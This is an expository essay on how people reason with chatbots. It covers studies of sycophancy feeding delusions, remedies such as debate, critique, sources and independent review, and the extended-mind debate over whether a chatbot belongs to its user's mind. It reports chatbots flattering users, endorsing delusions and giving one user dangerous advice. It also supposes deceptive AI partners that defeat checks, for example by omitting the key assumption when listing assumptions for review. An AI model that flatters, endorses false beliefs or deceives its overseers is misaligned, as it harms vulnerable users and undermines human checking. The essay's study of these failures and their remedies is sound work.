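Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, examined who was influencing whom in chat logs from 19 people, which were collected in much the same way. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each such message raised the chance of another one along four paths: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, user to user, and chatbot to chatbot.

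A statistical model that included the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the chat logs much better than one that left it out. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but it faded quickly. The chatbots' effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbots' own earlier messages had the largest effect on their later ones, on average roughly tripling the odds that a chatbot message would endorse a delusion. The other three effects (user on chatbot, chatbot on user, and users' earlier messages on their later ones) raised the corresponding odds by about 30% to 50%.

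Neither Bayesian model includes this last path. Once a reply has called a theory revolutionary, that reply is part of the text the language model continues, and the next reply tends to stay consistent with it. A user may therefore keep getting support for the theory even after they stop pushing it. Measuring sycophancy from a single reply misses this part of the problem.

The method can show that one kind of message helps predict another, but not that one causes the other. If a user spends two hours on a theory of time travel, both the user and the AI will keep endorsing it partly because the subject hasn't changed. Mehta and colleagues say that they can't rule out such explanations, and that an experiment designed to cause delusions would be unethical.

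### Torres, Brooks and the question of cause

Chandra and colleagues begin with two cases that newspapers had reported in detail. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 such cases by late 2025, and reports had linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

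Cases like these show that a person can develop a bizarre belief during long conversations in which a chatbot supports it. Logs, when they survive, also record who raised an idea first and what the chatbot advised. The chatbot gave Torres specific and dangerous advice, which deserves criticism whatever caused the delusion.

We can't tell from these cases what would have happened without the chatbot. Torres was taking ketamine, which can itself distort a person's sense of reality. People also worked new technologies into their delusions long before chatbots. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 psychiatric paper on patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and Mehta and colleagues note that radio and television shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. A reply that endorsed a delusion may not have made it worse than another reply would have,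 because contradicting people with delusions often fails too.

A collection of cases also can't show how common the problem is. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, and some of them would have developed delusions that year anyway. The people in the chat-log studies came mostly from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, and anyone whose chatbot had talked them out of a strange belief would have had no reason to join.

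A stronger test would compare people who happened to use more and less sycophantic versions of the same chatbot. OpenAI could have run one such test when it withdrew the GPT-4o update in April 2025, by checking whether signs of delusion in conversations became rarer afterwards.

Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on. Similarly, the forewarned user in the simulation knows about sycophancy and sometimes spirals into a false belief anyway. She goes wrong only because she can't tell whether the chatbot picked a fact to support her belief or the fact just happens to support it, whereas Brooks may also have wanted his discovery to be real.

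## What makes joint reasoning more reliable?

Knowing about flattery doesn't fully protect a person from it, and neither does limiting the chatbot to facts. Other remedies change what the person does before asking, what the screen shows, how the AI behaves, or who else checks the result. Most of them take time that people hoped to save by using a chatbot.

### Answering before asking

People who work out an answer before consulting an AI have had to read some of the evidence, and they can compare the AI's reply with their own. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested this order with 393 people in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. Participants played a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, in exchange for the city dropping its lawsuits. They used seven documents of uneven quality, including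 a leaked cost estimate and a campaign pamphlet, to write an essay defending their decision.

Some participants could use a chatbot only during the first third of the session, some only during the last third, some throughout, and some not at all. The chatbot had all the documents. About half the participants had 10 minutes and the rest had 30. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and judging sources. One-sidedness is the gap between the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it.

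| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 3.79 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 3.34 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.42 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 4.41 | 2.99 |

When time was short, people who had the chatbot from the start did better than those who got it at the end, many of whom had no time left to use it. With 30 minutes, those who got it at the end did better. This reversal was statistically significant, but none of the differences in essay score between individual groups at 30 minutes was. The experiment therefore shows that the best time to consult an AI depends on how much time people have, but only suggests that waiting produces a better essay.

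There is stronger evidence that waiting to use the chatbot produces a more balanced essay. People who got the chatbot late made about as many arguments as people who never had it, but their essays were significantly less one-sided. Assuming every argument supported one side or the other, they averaged about 0.9 arguments against their own position, compared with about 0.4 for people who never had the chatbot. One participant wrote the essay, then asked the chatbot whether to take the offer and got a list of pros and cons. Others used their late access mainly for reassurance.

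Zhi and colleagues found no case in which their chatbot misreported a document, so their results can't show whether answering first helps people catch errors. Answering first also carries a risk they didn't test. If the patient types "I've concluded that diet is enough, do you agree?", she has done her own thinking, but she has also told the chatbot which answer she wants, and it may agree to please her. She would do better to write her conclusion on paper and ask the chatbot a neutral question.

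### Learning when to trust it

In most experiments on human-AI teams, people have little chance to learn how good the AI is. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* that this is partly why such teams rarely outperform the better of the human or the AI working alone. They reviewed the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and recorded whether people in each experimental condition could practise or were told the right answers. The typical study had a single session of 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback. Only ten studies included conditions with feedback.

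Berger and colleagues then compared synergy with and without feedback, on the same scale as the meta-analysis. It averaged −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, neither clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers. Synergy was then clearly negative without feedback (−0.31) and possibly positive with it (0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. They conclude that explanations help only people who can find out which ones to believe.

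That is plausible, but the figure for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 of the 370 results, and none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random. Researchers who tell participants the right answers may also choose tasks that are easier to learn. The pattern stayed in the same direction when Berger and colleagues controlled for the features recorded in the original meta-analysis, but an unrecorded feature could still explain it. However, most studies reported only average performance over a whole session, which would hide any improvement towards the end. More direct evidence comes from the experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which feedback more than halved how often a consistently wrong chatbot talked students out of a right answer.

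Feedback requires somebody who knows the answers. The patient can't get feedback on her own decision, but she could quiz the chatbot on things her pharmacist has already explained. She would need to ask many questions, because an AI that is wrong 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting ten in a row right. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time has about the same chance of getting sixty in a row right. Even then, she would learn only how reliable the chatbot is on questions like the ones she asked.

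Beginners have a harder time because they often can't recognize a wrong answer. *Educating minds with generative AI* suggests turning this into a lesson in which students check sources and evaluate an AI's factual claims together.

### Steps that make people think

Doctors and pilots use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. A *cognitive forcing function* does the same on a screen by making the user do some thinking before continuing. Buçinca and colleagues found that such steps reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least.

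Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried them on longer work. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, people did one of four things:

- named an assumption behind at least one step of the plan;
- picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed;
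- did both;
- clicked a button marked "Proceed".

People who named assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than people who considered a failed step, the group that accepted it most often. But none of the three groups that did extra thinking differed significantly from the control group, who just clicked "Proceed". People who named assumptions were more likely than the control group to change their first rating of the work, but this difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individuals.

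The results on accuracy contradict each other. In the raw percentages, people who named assumptions were the best at judging whether the AI's work contained an error. But in a statistical model that adjusts for individuals and tasks, their odds of judging correctly were less than half those of the control group. Accuracy on tasks with planted errors was also lower than on other tasks in the percentages, but higher in the model. A reversed label in one of the analyses would explain both contradictions, though the paper doesn't report one. The experiment therefore gives no firm reason to prefer any of these steps to a plain button.

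People's impressions also didn't match how well the steps worked. They rated the double exercise most helpful, although it produced no measurable improvement. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it. When asked to name an assumption, this person noticed that the plan relied on information the task hadn't supplied. So a prompt can start a useful check, but the experiment couldn't show that it does so often enough to matter.

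### Doubts and sources

An interface can also help by making answers easier to check. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, review work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treat reliance as a trade-off between effort and benefit. People check an answer when checking takes less effort than working it out themselves and seems worth it. On this view, an explanation helps if it makes an error easy to see, and otherwise only gives people more text to trust.

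An AI system can help users decide what to check by saying when it is unsure. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and were right more often. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. People still accepted some wrong answers with either wording. Hedging can also lead people to reject a correct answer. A warning to verify important information doesn't help users choose which replies to check if it appears on every reply.

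Sources let the user check a claim without relying on the AI's own reasoning. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, described by Welzel and Vincent, explanations made people trust both right and wrong answers, whereas clickable sources made them more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Sources are therefore the better choice, provided that they exist and support the claim. *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education*, a review of AI in surgical training, reports that some chatbots gave false or misattributed citations and that, in one study, more than 13% of open-ended answers contained fabricated content.

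Developers can reduce this problem by having the model answer from passages it retrieves from an approved collection, such as current clinical guidelines. Its links then lead to real documents, but the model can still cite the one trial in ten that supports what the patient hoped to hear.

### Models that argue back

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*, Sarkar (2025) proposes that AI should "challenge, not obey". The hidden-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths gives this idea some support. People found the rule more often with a chatbot that refuted their guesses than with the default chatbot, though they did better still with random examples. A model that always objects has the same fault as one that always agrees, because the user's opinion still determines its answers.

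An AI system can also ask questions instead of giving explanations. Danry and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, compared an AI that explained whether an argument was logically valid with one that turned its explanation into a question. People judged the arguments more accurately when the AI asked the question. Questions work best when the user already has the information she needs to answer them, as when she is looking for a flaw in an argument's logic. A patient asked about drug interactions would learn only that she doesn't know the answer.

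In that case, the model should say when it doesn't know the answer either. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, a model that admitted ignorance would have left people to work on their own, and they did better that way. Training a model to do this is difficult commercially as well as technically. People tend to prefer flattering replies, so a company that trains its model to object or decline to answer may lose customers to one that doesn't.

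In *debate*, two models or two people argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that each side will help the judge recognise falsehoods that the judge would otherwise miss. An early study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), showed people arguments and counter-arguments about a text they had little time to read. These people answered questions about the text no better than people who saw no arguments.

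Later experiments used longer exchanges and didn't let judges read the full text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debates between two people with conversations in which a single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after talking to the single expert. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and software to mark which of their quotations appeared in the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time after these debates, compared with 60% for judges who saw neither the text nor a debate.

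Both successes concern questions that a passage in a story can settle, and the marked quotations gave judges reliable evidence. Two models arguing about whether a small reduction in risk is worth a daily pill would have no such passage to quote. If the same developer trained both models on the same text, they might also share a mistake that neither would point out.

*Critique* needs only one extra model, which looks for faults in an answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained one to review code. It caught more errors than paid human reviewers, but it also reported errors that weren't there. People working with the critic caught about as many real errors as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. This combination is useful for people who can read code, but someone who can't has no way to tell the real errors from the false ones and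 has to trust the critic instead of the first model.

### A second person

The most obvious way for the patient to check the chatbot's answer is to ask her pharmacist. How much a second person adds depends on whether they judge independently. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. If the second simply adopts the first one's verdict, they catch 60%. Similarly, the groups of three studied by Shi and colleagues caught far fewer of the AI's errors when all their members could see its answers. The pharmacist should therefore hear the patient's question and medication list before hearing what the chatbot said.

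*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* lists what expert reviewers can check: the facts, the citations, whether the advice fits the particular patient, and how much harm a mistake would do. The potential harm can also help people decide what needs review. For example, nobody should stop taking a prescribed drug solely because a chatbot advised it.

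Some institutions turn such judgments into rules. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, organisations that use AI to identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation matters for the reason the groups of three illustrate. Such a rule takes skilled people's time, and it works only as long as they keep their skill. It also adds no protection if a reviewer confirms every match in two seconds, though doing so satisfies the wording.

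### Clark's cognitive hygiene

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Andy Clark argues that building "hybrid thinking systems" out of brains and tools is basic to human nature, so people should learn habits that protect their thinking rather than give up the tools. Adhikari describes this proposal, *extended cognitive hygiene*, as a set of critical practices that make delegated thinking contribute to a person's mind instead of degrading it. People should be as choosy about which mental processes they let an AI replace as about what they let into their own heads. In Adhikari's examples, a researcher can safely have AI convert a unit or fetch a reference, but loses a great deal by letting it decide which questions matter.

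Keeping a fallback for when the AI is unavailable would be another sensible habit. According to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who think with online services become vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks.

The proposal is hard to put into practice because a tool helps most when people use it without stopping to think about it, and hygiene seems to require them to stop. Margondai and colleagues identify automatic acceptance as the main way human-AI teams fail. Clark answers that much of the checking can become automatic too, because brains constantly estimate how reliable their sources are. Someone whose thermometer was wrong every Wednesday might come to ignore it on Wednesdays without noticing the habit. But such a habit can form only if people find out about the errors and the errors have some recognisable sign. A chatbot's false statements sound like its true ones, and the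 patient may never learn which were which, so she will have to do much of the checking deliberately.

Whether hygiene training helps is still an open question, but it would be fairly easy to study. Researchers could randomly assign people either to learn these habits or to spend the same time practising with a chatbot in their own way. A month later, everyone would get a mixture of right and wrong AI advice, with no reminder of the training. If the training works, the trained group should reject more of the wrong advice than the other group, but no more of the right advice. The researchers should also test people without AI, since Margondai and colleagues point out that how well a person and an AI perform together is a separate question from how working with the AI affects what the person can do alone.

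*Human-Centered AI Metacognition* develops a questionnaire on how people monitor their own thinking when they use AI, which would be easier to administer than the test. It could show whether people believe they have the habits, but it could not replace the test, because in the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, groups that performed quite differently rated their own critical thinking almost the same.

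### Which remedy for which failure?

A remedy that works well against honest error can be useless against a partner that flatters or deceives.

| Remedy | Honest error | Flattery | A partner trying to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Helps if the user knows something about the subject | Helps if she keeps her answer to herself | Weak, since it can argue her out of her answer |
| Feedback on earlier answers | Helps with similar questions | Helps if the feedback comes from elsewhere | Fails if it is truthful until the answer that matters |
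| Forcing steps | Unproven | Unproven | Weak, especially if the AI writes the prompts |
| Stated doubt | Helps if it matches the real error rate | Little help | Fails, because it can fake confidence |
| Sources | Help against fabrication | Don't reveal one-sided selection | Expose false citations, but not omissions |
| Debate or critique | Helps if the models make different mistakes | Helps if the critic doesn't know her opinion | Helps only if the critic is independent and she can check its evidence |
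| An independent person or measurement | Helps | Helps | Helps, if the partner can't influence it |

Several of these entries are inferences from how the remedies work, because researchers have tested most of the remedies only against honest errors or planted ones. One is the entry for forcing steps. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, a language model wrote the assumptions that people chose from. This did no harm there, but a deceptive model could list harmless assumptions and leave out the one that mattered.

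The patient can also test for flattery easily. With the memory feature off, she can open two new conversations, say in one that she favours the statin and in the other that she'd rather avoid it, and ask the same question in both. If the recommendation changes with her stated preference, it contains little information about statins. If it stays the same, she can rule out this kind of flattery, but both answers could still contain the same error or reflect a sales instruction that applies whatever she says.

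People dealing with a deceptive AI need checks that it can't predict or control. A hospital that uses an AI for thousands of cases can check a random 10% of them. If the AI makes one false claim in each of 20 cases, and a check always reveals a false claim, the hospital has an 88% chance of catching at least one. But the patient is making a single decision, and checking at the same rate would leave her with a 90% chance of missing a lie that affects it. She should instead identify the claim her choice depends on, such as that the supplement works as well as a statin, and check it with someone who gains nothing from the sale.

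## Is the AI part of the user's mind?

Suppose the patient keeps using the chatbot after she has decided about the statin. It stores her test results and reactions to drugs, and she asks it about every new medicine. According to the *extended mind* thesis, an outside resource that someone uses in the right way can literally be part of that person's mind. If this is true of her chatbot, reading its notes is a way of remembering, and a company that edits the notes is changing her memory. Otherwise, she is consulting a source, however often she does it.

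### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind*, by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), starts from the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her head in about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen in about a third of that time. Kirsh and Maglio found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would call the implant's work thinking. The button does the same job outside the skull, and excluding it for that reason alone would assume what is in dispute, that thinking happens only inside the head.

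The general rule is the *parity principle*. Something in the world is part of thinking if it does a job that we would unhesitatingly call part of thinking when done in the head.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because people hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook.

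Clark and Chalmers see no point in saying instead that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook. He relies on the notebook in nearly everything he does, so every explanation of his behaviour would then need an extra step about the notebook. They consider this as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

They also imagine a Twin Otto, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. He is physically identical to Otto, but the two men have different beliefs. Twin Otto's entry is false, but it is still his belief.

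Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers point to four features of Otto's:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant (constant availability).
- He can get the information without difficulty (easy access).
- He accepts what he reads automatically (automatic endorsement).
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there (past endorsement).

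Clark and Chalmers are least sure about requiring past endorsement, since people might acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. In a footnote, they explain that they listed their names in order of how strongly they believed the thesis as a whole.

### Complementary parts and degrees of integration

The parity principle can seem to require that an outside resource work like the part of the brain it stands in for. Otto's notebook doesn't work like human memory, because its entries stay as they are while memories fade and blend into each other. *Enacting Media* describes a "second wave" of theories that treat this difference as an advantage. On these theories, which the philosopher John Sutton did much to develop, outside resources matter because they *complement* the brain by doing what it does badly. Richard Menary's theory of cognitive integration emphasises the learned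 skill of handling these resources. A child doing long multiplication on paper, for example, has to learn where to write each digit. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* contrasts this emphasis on manipulation with the view that only a tool's causal role counts.

A chatbot does well on complementarity, because it can summarise forty trials in a minute and the patient can describe how her legs felt on the last drug.

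Richard Heersmink asks how closely a person and a resource are integrated, rather than whether the resource is part of her mind, and he uses eight dimensions to answer. Four of them match Osler's: information flow, access, trust and tailoring. The others are how long the person has used the resource, how fluently she uses it, how easily she understands what it contains, and how much it has changed her thinking. The patient's chatbot ranks high on most of these, though four evenings of use can hardly have changed how she thinks.

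*System 0* argues that AI meets key conditions of this kind. Giuseppe Riva, one of the researchers behind the idea, told Communications of the ACM that it began when he and a colleague searched for a restaurant in Los Angeles on Google Maps and their phones showed them quite different choices. Riva concluded that AI now shapes what people consider before either quick intuition or slow deliberation begins. The different results are good evidence of tailoring, but targeted advertisements also shape what people consider, and few would call them part of their minds.

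A high integration score also doesn't show that the resource is good, because trust raises the score whether or not the resource deserves it. A chatbot that wins trust by flattery would count as better integrated.

### The conditions applied to a chatbot

The patient's chatbot stores some facts that she told it to remember, such as the name of an antibiotic that once gave her a rash. It also writes answers that nobody has seen before. The original conditions apply very differently to the stored facts and the new answers.

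| Condition | Otto's notebook | The patient's stored facts | A new answer about statins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Yes | Yes, if she consults the chatbot about most health decisions | The same |
| Easy access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic endorsement | Yes | Usually | Only if she doesn't check it |
| Past endorsement | Yes | Yes, if she wrote or approved them | No |

Availability and access are no longer much of an obstacle to counting an AI as part of the user's mind. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of their criteria unless a person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, but a great many people now fit that description.

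The condition of automatic endorsement is harder to meet. Otto doesn't check his notebook. If the patient checks the chatbot's answers, she isn't endorsing them automatically. If she stops checking, she will accept its errors, as people usually did in the experiments on cognitive surrender. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used language model doesn't meet the original conditions, because it is "consulted, not extended".

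*What "extended me" knows* (Clark, 2015) discusses a related dilemma. On one influential theory, knowing something takes skill on the knower's part. People have to pay some attention to a tool to use it skilfully, but the more it resembles a part of the mind, the less they attend to it. Clark's solution, as with cognitive hygiene, is that the brain does the checking automatically.

People don't seem to endorse all their biological memories automatically either. Someone who only vaguely remembers locking the door goes back to look. A fairer condition would require the patient to accept what she reads by default but doubt it when something seems wrong. Her stored facts can meet this condition, because she would probably notice if the chatbot named the wrong antibiotic. The chatbot's claims about drug trials mostly can't, because she knows too little to be suspicious.

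A new answer clearly fails the condition that the patient must have endorsed the information in the past. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether to drop that condition, but without it, the patient would already believe whatever the chatbot was going to tell her about almost any subject, even Mongolian tax law. She might even believe contradictory things, because the chatbot could recommend the statin if she asked a neutral question, but a diet first if she said that she disliked pills. Otto's notebook contains the same address however he feels about museums, whereas the chatbot has no single answer that could have been the patient's belief before she asked.

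This is a good reason to deny that unread answers are among her beliefs, but the chatbot could still play a role in her *reasoning*. Clark and Chalmers count rotating a Tetris shape with a button and multiplying on paper as thinking, even though the person hasn't endorsed the result beforehand in either case.

The parity principle helps less here than it does with Tetris. Comparing ten trials would certainly be thinking if it happened in the patient's head. It would also be thinking if it happened in her pharmacist's head, but then it would be the pharmacist's thinking. Clark and Chalmers did not have to settle whose thinking it was in their main examples, because it could not have belonged to a button or a notebook. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) argues that using generative AI goes beyond ordinary extended cognition and is closer to thinking with other people.

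Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's mind can include part of another's. In an unusually interdependent couple, a husband might hold some of his wife's beliefs, much as the notebook holds Otto's. They suggest that a waiter could also hold a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals. This requires a great deal of trust and reliance, as well as easy access, all of which a user can have with a chatbot.

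### The case for extension

Clark's broader case starts from *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce its errors. On this theory, people plan partly by estimating how much error each possible action would leave. In *Extending the Predictive Mind* (2022), Clark argues that this naturally leads people to use outside resources, and that it explains how they pick the right one at the right moment. The patient would search her memory or open the chatbot for the same reason, because she expects it to leave her less uncertain. Clark's 2025 paper *Extending Minds with Generative AI* applies this view to chatbots.

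The theory explains well why people use tools, but it is less helpful for deciding which tools become part of their minds. The patient would phone her pharmacist for the same reason she uses a tool, and that wouldn't make the pharmacist part of her mind.

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask instead whether a language model can have an extended mind. They built Digital Andy, a version of GPT-3.5 connected to a database of 58 of Clark's publications. When someone asks a question, an app finds the most relevant passages and sends them to the model along with the question. When asked "Who is Otto?", the model without the database discussed the Germanic origins of the name, while the version with the database correctly described the man with the notebook.

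The model also identified Otto without the database when the researchers only told it to answer as Clark, so it must have learned about Otto in training. This redundancy raises the question of whether a resource can extend a mind that already holds the same information. Smart and colleagues think it can. If someone who could multiply 777 by 999 in her head does it on paper instead, the paper is still part of her calculation because she actually uses it. By the same reasoning, the patient's chatbot could extend her mind even on questions she could have answered alone.

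They nevertheless conclude that Digital Andy isn't extended. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the app looks things up for the model and then prompts it to write. Since the process begins and ends with the app, one could just as well say that the model is part of the app's extended system. In a footnote, the three philosophers say that they don't all agree on how much this matters and that the paper gives the lead author's view. A model that itself determined when to search, as newer ones do, would avoid the problem.

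The patient passes this test with an ordinary chatbot because she starts the conversation and uses the result. A personal agent, however, could act before she asks. If it detects that a prescription is running out, compares the alternatives and then requests her approval for one, the process begins and ends with the agent. By Smart and colleagues' reasoning, she would then look more like part of the agent's routine than the reverse.

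Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, defend a broader kind of extension. They are responding to Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, who define AI extenders as tools that are not autonomous. Cassinadri and Bianchini argue that an autonomous AI can extend a person's cognition too, and that extension doesn't have to improve it. They distinguish three relationships between a person and an AI, using a classification by Marco Fasoli:

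- A *constitutive* resource makes the task possible at all, as a text does for reading.
- A *complementary* resource supports something the person also does, as a map supports her sense of direction.
- A *substitutive* resource does most of the work for her, as satellite navigation does when it tells her where to turn.

Whether a resource complements a person's reasoning or substitutes for it depends on how the person uses it. A driver who has memorised the route and glances at the navigation system twice uses it as a complement. The chatbot complements the patient's reasoning if it finds trials that she then compares, and substitutes for it if she asks only whether to take the drug. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, see a risk of substitution among students, which may reduce their own mental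 activity.

The thesis that a chatbot can be part of a user's mind is easier to defend if it doesn't require the chatbot to improve the user's thinking. People's minds contain bad habits and false memories, so evidence that chatbots weaken reasoning doesn't by itself show that chatbots are outside the mind. But substitution is a separate difficulty, because if the patient copies a verdict she couldn't explain, little of her own reasoning remains for the chatbot to extend.

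### Connected to a mind or part of it?

The best-known objection, from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that a causal connection doesn't make one thing part of another. They joke about a pencil that supposedly thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. On the rival view, *embedded cognition*, people's thinking depends heavily on tools but doesn't include them.

Defenders of extension reply that a part of the mind needn't be able to think by itself, since a single neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either. They add that the notebook qualifies because of the role it plays in Otto's life, not because he touches it. Adams and Aizawa answer that it can't play the right role because ink, unlike thoughts, has only the meaning people give it. Whether anything inside a language model has meaning of its own is disputed. But even if something does, that wouldn't make the model's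 thinking part of the patient's, just as the pharmacist's thinking doesn't become hers when they talk on the phone.

It is hard to find an observation that would decide between the two views. Clark and Chalmers note that taking away the outside part of a coupled system lowers a person's competence, as removing part of the brain would. In the interview with Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger also proposed removal as a test. Jara-Ettinger said that people could not have invented rocket ships without anything to write on, but that people who don't use ChatGPT don't seem fundamentally different from those who do. But embedded cognition also predicts that people do worse without their tools. A removal test measures how much someone depends on a resource, and people can depend on things that are plainly outside their minds, such as electric light.

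Critics also object that if a notebook can be part of the mind, so can every library a person could visit, and the mind would grow without limit. For stored beliefs, the original conditions provide a limit. Clark and Chalmers would be much less willing to credit Otto with a belief if he had looked something up only once in a guidebook. But a chatbot's new answers meet those conditions only if one drops the requirement that the person endorsed the information in the past, and that requirement provided much of the limit. A defender can still say that the chatbot is part of the patient's mind only while she is reasoning with it, though her mind would then grow and shrink several times a day. Clark and Chalmers accept something similar when they imagine a memory module that people plug into their brains when they need it.

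### Opaque, independent and owned by someone else

Other objections concern features that notebooks lack. Not being able to see how the chatbot reaches an answer doesn't by itself put it outside the patient's mind, because she can't see how her brain retrieves a name either. Opacity is more worrying when combined with ease of use. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, note the risk of using a device so smoothly that one no longer notices it, without understanding how it works. They give the example of a taxi driver who has learned the city through a navigation app and drives very competently with it, but would have almost no navigation skills without it.

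They also follow Hernández-Orallo and Vold in distinguishing a person extended by an AI from a team of two. The driver and her app form one extended agent because the app isn't autonomous. An AI that plans its own searches and chooses what to report seems closer to a teammate. Cassinadri and Bianchini reject autonomy as the criterion, and their view has some support from how memory works, since people don't choose which memories come to mind. An AI that works independently can still serve the patient's purpose, but one that pursues a different purpose is much harder to call part of her mind.

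Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* warns that people are extending their minds into things that other parties, such as companies, own, monitor and partly manipulate for their own interests. Telakivi and colleagues add that a person may lose control over who can see the contents of her mental life. To deal with questions of control in human-AI pairs, Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes adding a condition called maintainability to the original conditions for counting something as part of a person's mind.

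Ownership by itself seems irrelevant. If a hospital leased a patient a memory implant, the memories would still be hers. Clark and Chalmers point out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, but that this possibility doesn't deprive her of her beliefs. They suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On their view, company control is a reason to protect people like Otto, but it doesn't show that their minds are confined to their bodies. The surgeon's tampering is only a possibility, though, whereas developers routinely replace a chatbot's model and rewrite its instructions, often without the user knowing what changed.

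### Testing whether the chatbot is a part

Philosophers of science use *mutual manipulability* to distinguish the parts of a mechanism from things that merely affect it. The heart is part of the circulatory system because changing the heart changes a person's circulation, and putting more demand on the circulation, say by running upstairs, changes what the heart does. Lowering the oxygen in a room makes people worse at arithmetic, but giving them harder sums doesn't noticeably change the oxygen, so the air affects their arithmetic without being part of the mechanism.

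*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* proposes applying the criterion from Kaplan (2012) to people and AI. Researchers would change the model's memory, context or training and see whether the person's reasoning changes. They would also change the person's goals or prompts and see whether the model's output and internal activity change.

Experiments with other aims have already found influence in both directions. Batista and Griffiths changed how often people discovered the hidden rule by altering only a chatbot's instructions, and other researchers changed models' answers by having users state an opinion. But a conversation with a pharmacist also involves influence in both directions, because what the pharmacist says affects the patient's reasoning and the patient's goals affect what the pharmacist says. The proposal therefore also requires a high degree of integration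 on Heersmink's dimensions, though it doesn't say how high.

A more informative experiment would compare the chatbot with a human adviser, such as a pharmacist, and with the person's own memory. Suppose several hundred people have used a chatbot for months to store harmless facts about themselves and have agreed to let researchers alter some of these facts. The researchers change one fact in the chatbot's notes for some participants, have a human adviser tell others the same false fact, and use suggestive questions to distort the memories of the rest. They then check whether participants notice the error and whether they later present the false fact as something they know or something they were told. To test whether changes in the person affect the chatbot, the researchers also give people a new goal and check whether the chatbot starts selecting different information even when nobody mentions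 the goal again.

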